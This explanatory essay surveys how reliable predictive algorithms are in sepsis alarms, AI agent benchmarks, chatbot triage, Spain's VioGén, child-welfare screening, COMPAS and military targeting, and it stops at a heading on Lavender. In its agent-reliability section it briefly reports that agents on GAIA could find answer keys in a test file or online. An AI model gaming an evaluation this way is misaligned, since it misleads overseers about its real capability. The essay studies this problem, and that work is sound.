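Hospitals could fill much of this gap, because they hold both the algorithm's output and the patient's later diagnosis. Many never compare the two, and few publish the results. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis alarms without first testing them on their own patients. Their study covered nine hospitals, while Epic reports that 731 use the second version. The hospitals in the Boston and Mass General Brigham studies were running it without showing its scores to staff.

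The published results may therefore be better than what most patients experience. A hospital with researchers who can evaluate an alarm probably also has staff who can choose a suitable threshold and turn the alarm off if it doesn't work. The published results could also be worse than what most patients experience, because large academic hospitals treat sicker patients, for whom the Epic models have been less accurate. Nobody can say which effect is larger without results from ordinary hospitals.

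Hospitals rarely announce that they have stopped using an algorithm. If a hundred hospitals had switched off the first Epic model because it was useless, the published record would look much the same as if they had all kept it.

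## Are language models and AI agents becoming more reliable, or only more capable?

A hospital can count how often a sepsis alarm is right because the alarm has only one job. A language model's reliability is harder to measure because people can use it for almost any task. Developers increasingly use these models to run "agents", programs that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a customer's booking. Agents can do far more than they could in 2024, but their reliability has improved much less, and they still often fail at a task they completed a minute earlier.

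### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and that its attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^k

Researchers use pass@k for the chance that a system succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If a system succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run five attempts and recognise the one that works, while pass^5 is closer to what a hospital needs when five patients arrive with the same problem.

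An agent that always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20 also averages 80%, but for this agent both figures are 80%. It is much easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks not to give it. Average accuracy does not distinguish it from the first agent.

Errors also compound within a task. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the agent will complete only 37% of such tasks:

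| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. An agent that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes moves from the first row of the table to the second. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, for example when an agent looks up the wrong patient and then reasons correctly from the wrong records.

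### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate reliability from capability. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers and can change their bookings. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

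Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then had a language model reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made some of the agent's tools fail and changed data formats, for instance by writing dates differently. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record of the agent's actions for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

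From these tests they calculated scores from 0 to 1 for four properties:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve similar actions, and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, with a maximum of 1.
- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its success.
- Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm the violation could do.

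The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. They acknowledge that the score does not measure reliability in the engineering sense, because nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an agent, or what range of tasks and conditions it should handle.

The part of the consistency score that matters most for life-and-death decisions is whether the outcome stays the same. For one task, it is

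outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task on which the agent succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one on which it fails five times. Four successes or one give 0.36, and three or two give 0.04. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. An earlier draft of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with a mixed result, and so made agents look less consistent than they were.

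### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores behind this conclusion, averaged over the two benchmarks. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 models:

| | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
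|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 67% | 99% |

Whether the rise from 0.69 to 0.85 is small depends partly on the scale. The rise halves the gap to a perfect score, and robustness had little room to improve. The separate scores are more informative than the combined one.

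Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the overall difference between these two models, but its score depends partly on accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score equal to its accuracy. If it learns to complete more tasks, its score rises, even though it is no better at recognising its own mistakes. The same is true of the calibration score. Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Some of this improvement is probably real, since Claude Opus 4.7 consistently understated its confidence on GAIA.

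To know which answers to recheck, a doctor needs an agent whose confidence separates its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination and measure it with the same kind of ranking score used for the sepsis alarms, where guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate model made far fewer mistakes than the least accurate one, but its discrimination score was 0.54, compared with 0.57, so its stated confidence was almost no help in finding those mistakes. Across all the models, discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

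Rule-breaking has fallen substantially, which matters because an agent may do harm while completing its task. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a few, such as exposing private data, could be reason enough not to use an agent where the stakes are high.

Most agents' high robustness scores deserve some caution because the test probably exposed them to few failures. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. But in their published procedure, the test software then retries a faulty call up to three times, with successive success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only about one time in ten, so the agent would see a failure in only about 2% of calls.

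Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page on GAIA, the model with the best overall reliability completed 68.5% of tasks with the original wording, but lost almost a quarter of those successes when the researchers reworded the instructions. The worst-affected model lost a third. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a small misreading does more damage on open-ended tasks because it can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

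Consistency showed the least progress. *Agent*, the Princeton University tracker's page on GPT-5.5, reports that the model, which OpenAI released in April 2026, completed 62.8% of GAIA tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.60. A task scores either 0.36 or 0.04 for consistency when the model succeeds on some runs and fails on others, so GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on roughly 40% to 60% of the tasks. The most accurate model on GAIA had a consistency of 0.84, which implies mixed results on 17% to 25% of tasks. Trying either model once on each task would not have shown which successes were luck.

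The consistency score can also hide progress. The least accurate model on GAIA completed 12.9% of tasks and also scored 0.84 for consistency, because it failed nearly all the others every time. An agent that goes from always failing to always succeeding becomes far more useful but ends up with the same consistency score. A better measure for hospitals would be the share of tasks the agent never fails.

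Two-thirds of the overall consistency score is based on the agent's actions and its use of resources. The researchers found that agents usually chose similar actions across runs but took them in a different order. The changing order makes an agent harder to audit, but it matters much less to a patient as long as every order leads to the right treatment.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

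Two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, so accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable a model is. Some people argue that developers need only make agents more capable, because an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence in every answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. That gap is likely to persist because researchers design harder tests as models improve.

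The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because an agent with very high but imperfect accuracy must still be fairly consistent. If a is an agent's average accuracy, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, but it rises to 0.96 at 99%.

A system that is 99% accurate might still be hard to use safely. A hospital assistant with that accuracy would get 100 of every 10,000 requests wrong. If all 100 errors concerned one drug, the hospital could stop using the assistant for that drug, but if they occurred at random, staff would have to check all 10,000 answers. The 99% would also apply only to conditions like those of the test, and an agent that misreads reworded instructions may be much less accurate with real users. The reply therefore holds for any system that still makes mistakes its users cannot tolerate.

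How much reliability an agent needs depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since someone who asks for ideas would not want the same list every time.

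Their results have limits. Neither benchmark involves danger to life, and 26 airline tasks are very few. They ran each benchmark with only one kind of supporting software, and other software might change the results. A language model judged which rules the agents had broken, and it may have made mistakes. They also excluded deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. Before the final version, they discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites, which can make an agent appear more capable than it is. They then blocked these routes.

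### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to a review of its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, then gives the same tasks to language models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and the horizons of newer models doubled about every seven months over the following six years.

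METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* (late 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, similar to those of earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on how much failure a user will accept.

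If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, as in the simple model of compounding errors, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual figure is much lower, probably because some short tasks are hard for Opus 4.5 for reasons unrelated to their length.

METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^s

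Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and s measures how steeply success declines. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, which makes s about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.85 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The same curves can be extended to higher success rates:

| | 50% | 80% | 99% (extended) | 99.9% (extended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 45 seconds | 3 seconds |
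| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

The last two columns show how quickly a long horizon can shrink when a user demands the reliability that a hospital or an airline would want. They should not be taken as measurements, because METR did not design its tasks to measure such rare failures, and no useful task takes a tenth of a second.

Both horizons have continued to rise. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. This is progress in reliability as well as capability, because a model with longer horizons also succeeds more often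 on tasks that models could already do. If both horizons of Opus 4.5 doubled, its success rate on a 27-minute task would rise from 80% to about 86%.

If that pace continued and the curve kept its shape, a model would need about 14 doublings, or nearly five years, to reach 99.9% on a 27-minute task. But the shape may change. For example, an agent that misunderstood one instruction in 200, regardless of task length, would never reach 99.9%, even if its 50% and 80% horizons kept doubling. Only a direct test could show whether a model had reached 99.9%, and by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

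### Health advice from chatbots

Many people already ask language models about their symptoms. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then said what condition the patient might have and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use.

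When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the group without an assigned chatbot.

The models had most of the necessary medical knowledge, but much of it was lost in the conversation. Users often left out important symptoms and did not always recognise the correct suggestion among several. Wording also affected the advice. When two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A medical exam would not reveal this weakness, because its questions already contain the relevant facts.

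*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) tests whether a model's choice between two options stays the same when the question changes. The procedure first repeats the question, then rewords it or reverses the order of the options, then adds plausible details, and finally moves to related situations. A recommendation that changes at either of the first two stages gets no support. In the paper's tests, recommendations that passed more stages also tended to be ones on which people agreed. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and a model that gave the same wrong medical advice every time would pass.

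A newer product had trouble even without a confused user. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026, when its newest models belonged to the GPT-5 series. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex or whether relatives played down the symptoms, for 960 answers in total.

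ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its answers about emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients who had a dangerous complication of diabetes or were close to respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two. Its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change when relatives played down the symptoms.

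The 52% is not an estimate of how many emergencies the system misses among real users, because the researchers chose cases to test its limits, and 16 versions of one case are not 16 independent patients. In ordinary use, patients might also reveal the danger when answering follow-up questions, although Bean and colleagues' results suggest that information can just as easily be lost in conversation. Even so, missing severe emergencies in complete, professionally written descriptions is a serious failure for a product that the public uses on its own.

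The results from Kenya were better. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

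These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which made the model, also helped run the study. Still, the study involved real patients and a comparison group, which most tests of language models lack.

GPT-4o did not help members of the public who had to decide what to tell it and what to believe, but it did help trained clinicians whose notes already contained the important facts. Both the British and the Kenyan study included GPT-4o, so a better model cannot explain the difference in results. The three studies also do not show whether health advice has improved since 2024, because each set a different task. Repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with a current model would test this directly.

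## How well do algorithms predict violence, abuse and reoffending?

Most algorithms that predict how people will behave are much simpler than a language model. They can sort people into groups with clearly different chances of violence or arrest, and they usually do this somewhat better than professionals using their own judgement. They are far worse at predicting which individuals will kill. Complex models have so far improved little on simple ones.

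### From answers to a decision

The simplest risk scores are counts of answers. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) describes how British police ask the victim a list of questions, known as DASH, after a domestic incident and add up the "yes" answers. A statistical score instead gives each answer a weight, which its developers estimate from past cases.

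Suppose a score starts at −3, and adds 1.2 if the attacker used a weapon and 0.8 if the violence has recently got worse. Logistic regression turns the total into a probability of another attack:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A woman with neither warning sign has a predicted risk of about 5%. The risk is 14% if a weapon is the only sign and 27% if both signs are present. If the police protect everyone above 20%, only the woman with both signs gets protection.

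Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini explain in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) that many classifiers work in these two steps. Courts can use the same method to decide whether to detain a defendant, and counties to decide whether to investigate a family, but different people suffer from the errors. Women go unprotected if the police set the threshold for protection too high, while a court that sets the threshold for detention too low jails people who would have done no harm. Statistics cannot show which error is worse, and the choice of threshold also depends on how many officers and jail cells there are.

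### How VioGén works

Spain introduced VioGén in July 2007. By January 2025 it had handled the cases of more than 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry order that sets the current rules. The rules and a new version of the software, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025.

Police officers must fill in the form themselves, never leaving it to the victim. They should check her account against witnesses, documents and what officers saw at the scene. They must complete an assessment before she leaves the station, and have up to 72 hours to revise it. The previous version of the form had 35 questions, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. They included whether the violence had escalated in the past six months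 and whether the woman had told her partner she wanted to leave. Some answers, such as those about jealousy or suicidal behaviour, counted for more. The government had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

The software assigns one of four levels, each with compulsory protection. The case numbers below come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025):

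| Risk level | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Protection includes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 (85%) | Safety advice, and a request that the attacker hand in any licensed weapons |
| Medium | 14,753 (14%) | Occasional patrols at the woman's home, workplace and children's school |
| High | 988 (0.9%) | Frequent checks on the attacker's movements, and a request for electronic tracking |
| Extreme | 23 (0.02%) | Permanent protection by officers in person |

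Officers reassess extreme cases within 72 hours, high ones within seven days and medium ones within 30. They may raise the risk level but not lower it. In 2024, before VioGén 2 was introduced, Spanish officials said police still accepted the score about 95% of the time.

Judges also use the scores. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state.

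The 2025 rules abolished the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", partly because some women in that group later suffered serious attacks. Dropping that label is more honest, but it may have changed little about how the system ranks women. The Star reports that about 85% of active cases were in the lowest levels in November 2024, and the single "low" level held the same share a year later.

VioGén also flags cases of "special relevance", in which a combination of warning signs makes very serious or lethal violence more likely, and cases in which children may be in danger. AlgorithmWatch shows why the second flag matters with a 2018 case in which a father killed his two daughters after the police had rated their mother's case as low risk. For flagged cases, the system recommends that the courts order a further expert assessment. But Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas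 de violencia de género están saturadas* that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist, although a senior prosecutor considers VioGén 2 a good tool.

### Women killed after a low rating

Between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not release the women's risk ratings, so the New York Times reviewed judicial reports that gave the ratings for 98 of them. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98, or 56%, as negligible or low risk.

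About 83% of active cases had those lower ratings in 2024, so about 83% of the deaths should have been in that group if the ratings had contained no information. The figures imply instead that women with higher ratings were killed nearly four times as often per case. This estimate is rough, because it compares deaths over 12 years with the caseload at one time, and because protection may have saved some women in the higher group. The ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, or that a different partner committed them. A different partner is a fair defence of the score, but the delay is a weaker one, since the police are supposed to reassess women as their situation changes.

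Some errors stem from incomplete information. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in Madrid. She was tired and wanted to end the police interview. Neighbours who had heard her screams said that nobody had questioned them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

Even if every answer were accurate, killings would be hard to predict because they are rare. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed. At that rate, the 104,666 cases active in July 2026 would lead to about 31 deaths. La Opinión de Murcia's *Interior detecta en VioGén 104.666 casos activos de víctimas de violencia* (2026) reports that 13,464 of those cases were flagged as being of special relevance. Even if the flagged cases included all 31 women, only about 1 in 430 would end in a killing. If the police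 concentrated on the 1,179 cases rated high or extreme, the share could be at most 1 in 38. They would probably also miss many of the women, because most men who kill show the same warning signs as thousands who do not. No realistic questionnaire could avoid both missed cases and false alarms. Many of these false alarms are still useful, because a woman whose partner would not kill her may need protection from being beaten.

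VioGén's main purpose is to predict repeat violence, which is far more common. The ministry found that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Most people would not call 14%, or about one in seven, a low risk. The ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Some of this fall may be due to VioGén, but Spain changed other policies in those years, and if more women began to report less serious violence, the repeat rate would have fallen anyway.

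The number of women killed each year is a poor measure of whether VioGén 2 is better. El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026) reports that 1,054 of the 1,356 women killed since 2003 had never filed a complaint, so the system usually had no chance to assess them. Even a correct rating may not be enough to protect a woman. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died three weeks after seeking help, when her former partner allegedly let himself in with his own key and set fire to her home. In August 2026, men killed two women on the same day despite restraining orders, according to El Periódico Extremadura's *Más de 500 casos de violencia de género están en riesgo medio* (2026). *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that, by late November, eight victims had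 such orders when they died.

### Predicting which children are in danger

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm since 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite the county as the first in the United States to use an algorithm to identify families most in need of intervention. When someone calls the county's hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches public records about the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor objects.

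The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Removal is easier to record than abuse, but it depends on officials' decisions. If officials remove children from poor families more readily, a tool trained on their decisions will rate poor families as more dangerous. The tool also has more data on families who use public services than on those who pay for private ones, so it could miss abuse in wealthier homes.

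Some evidence suggests that the score measures more than the county's habits. In a 2020 paper, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, some of whom had built the tool, compared its scores with hospital records. Children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries, an outcome that the county does not decide. This supports the ranking, but many injuries are accidents, and poverty raises the risk of those too.

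*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the final decision, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that staff made better decisions, because nobody knows how many children in each group were in danger.

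### COMPAS and the untrained volunteers

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid tested it in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), using records from Broward County, Florida. They recruited people online, gave them short descriptions of 1,000 defendants, and asked whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. The descriptions included age, sex, current charge and previous offences.

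COMPAS was right for 65% of these defendants. The volunteers' majority vote was right for 67%, as was a model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for about 55% of them.

The volunteers learned after each answer whether it was correct, which a judge rarely does. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and found that people did worse without this feedback, and that algorithms often beat them when both had more information. The comparison with the two-variable model does not depend on feedback, and it is more damaging to COMPAS because a court has little reason to buy a secret formula if it can get the same accuracy from two facts.

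### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people in Broward County who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and both claims were broadly correct.

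An invented example shows how that can happen. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and the score is equally well calibrated for both, so 60% of people rated high reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Rated low | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
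| Share of non-reoffenders rated high | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high rating. Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). With b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and v for the share of high ratings that are correct, the false positive rate is

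[b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

If v and s are the same for two groups but b is not, the false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. The only exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are never wrong.

A court could make the error rates more equal by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat people with the same predicted risk differently. Courts would face this choice even with better software. The base rates are also questionable because they are based on arrests. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a score perfectly calibrated to arrests will overstate how many crimes they commit.

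### Statistical and clinical prediction

People may not predict better without a score. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies, and in nearly all of them a simple formula did at least as well as trained professionals. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals in 6% to 16%.

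A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, but it ignores any facts it wasn't designed to include. In Meehl's well-known example, a formula predicts that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go this week, even though he has just broken his leg. Spanish officers should be able to raise a rating for the same reason, since they may learn, for example, that a violent husband bought a gun that morning.

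The strongest modern case for algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, and found that judges had released almost half of the 1% with the highest predicted risk.

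The researchers could not just compare the model's decisions with the judges', because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Instead, they used the fact that some judges were more lenient than others, although all saw similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let the model choose more of them to jail, until it jailed as many as a strict judge would. Everyone the model left free had actually been released, so their outcomes were known. In the most favourable simulation, the model reduced failures by 25% without jailing more people, or jailed 42% fewer people without increasing failures.

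These large gains are theoretical. Judges may also consider aims that the model ignores, such as keeping a defendant in work. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

### Should predictions decide what happens to people?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues oppose many of these systems in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), even where the predictions are more accurate than human ones. They list seven recurring flaws. Several appear in the cases above, including targets that differ from what people care about and unequal errors between groups.

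Their most important argument is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A risk score estimates how much danger someone is in, but the police need to know how much their help would reduce that danger. Suppose patrols would cut one woman's risk from 40% to 38%, because they don't deter her former partner, and another woman's from 20% to 5%. A system that ranks by risk would send the patrol to the first woman, although a patrol would protect the second far more.

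They also object that people often cannot contest a prediction. A defendant who can dispute evidence of a past crime still has no way to prove that he would not commit one in future. This is a strong objection to jailing someone because of a score. It has less force against VioGén, where a high rating brings a woman protection, although it also leads the police to monitor a man who may not have been convicted. And when the police have too few officers to guard everyone, they have to predict who is in danger, whether they use an algorithm or their own judgment.

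### Are predictions improving?

The best test of whether more data and newer methods help is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on each family up to the child's ninth birthday. They asked the teams to predict six withheld outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

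The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used many methods, including complex machine learning, but they tended to make their largest errors on the same children.

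About 2,000 families were available for training, which is few for complex models, so larger data sets might give better results. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, related to those behind chatbots, that was trained on a larger data set, the Danish population's records of health, work and income. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and was about 11% better than the next-best method on the paper's measure. This is a real improvement, but death from illness often follows a recorded diagnosis, whereas violence has no equivalent warning.

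Better data can improve predictions more than a more complicated model. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared ways of predicting repeat domestic violence in Greater Manchester, England. Police risk ratings based on the DASH questionnaire were less accurate than predicting the most common outcome for everyone. Machine learning made more accurate predictions from the same answers, but models based on criminal records from the previous two years did better still, and adding the questionnaire answers barely improved them.

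Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They distinguish errors that more data could reduce from errors caused by events after the data were collected. A violent man may lose his job or learn of a new relationship a week after the police assess the risk. Frequent reassessment could catch such changes, but VioGén allows up to 30 days between assessments of medium-risk cases.

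## Can algorithms be relied on to choose targets in war?

An army looking for fighters in a crowded city faces the same statistical problem as a police force looking for violent men: most of the people it examines are not the people it is looking for. The army's mistakes are much harder to discover, though, and armed forces publish almost nothing about how often their systems are wrong. The little evidence available gives no good reason to rely on an algorithm to choose human targets, and it is far too limited to show whether such algorithms are improving.

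### Proposing a target and attacking one

A targeting tool searches intelligence, such as phone records and drone video, and proposes people or buildings to attack. Officers then decide whether to strike. The American military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Many drones in Ukraine fall between the two. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, a few armed drones have already struck targets on their own but such weapons are not yet widespread.

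The distinction matters in law, but it can mislead people about who makes the decision. If officers approve every name on a list within seconds, the tool has in effect chosen the targets. But a captain who switches on a ship's automatic gun to stop missiles over empty sea has made the important decision himself.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

For decades, armies have let machines engage targets when people would be too slow. The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can classify an incoming object and fire at it automatically. It is the best-documented case of what can go wrong when a machine identifies the target, although it was not data-driven in 2003, because programmers had written its rules by hand.

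On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because the criteria for that category were very broad. The Tornado's equipment for identifying it as friendly had probably failed. The soldiers believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot unit killed an American navy pilot after mistaking his jet for a ballistic missile.

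In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would have been enough to cause deaths. Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. Because enemy missiles were so rare, friendly aircraft made up 2 of the 11 objects it destroyed.

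The Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. This made sense for the mass missile attacks its designers had expected, in which a brief delay could be fatal. In Iraq, however, there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and the Board recommended giving operators more control.

### What is known about Lavender

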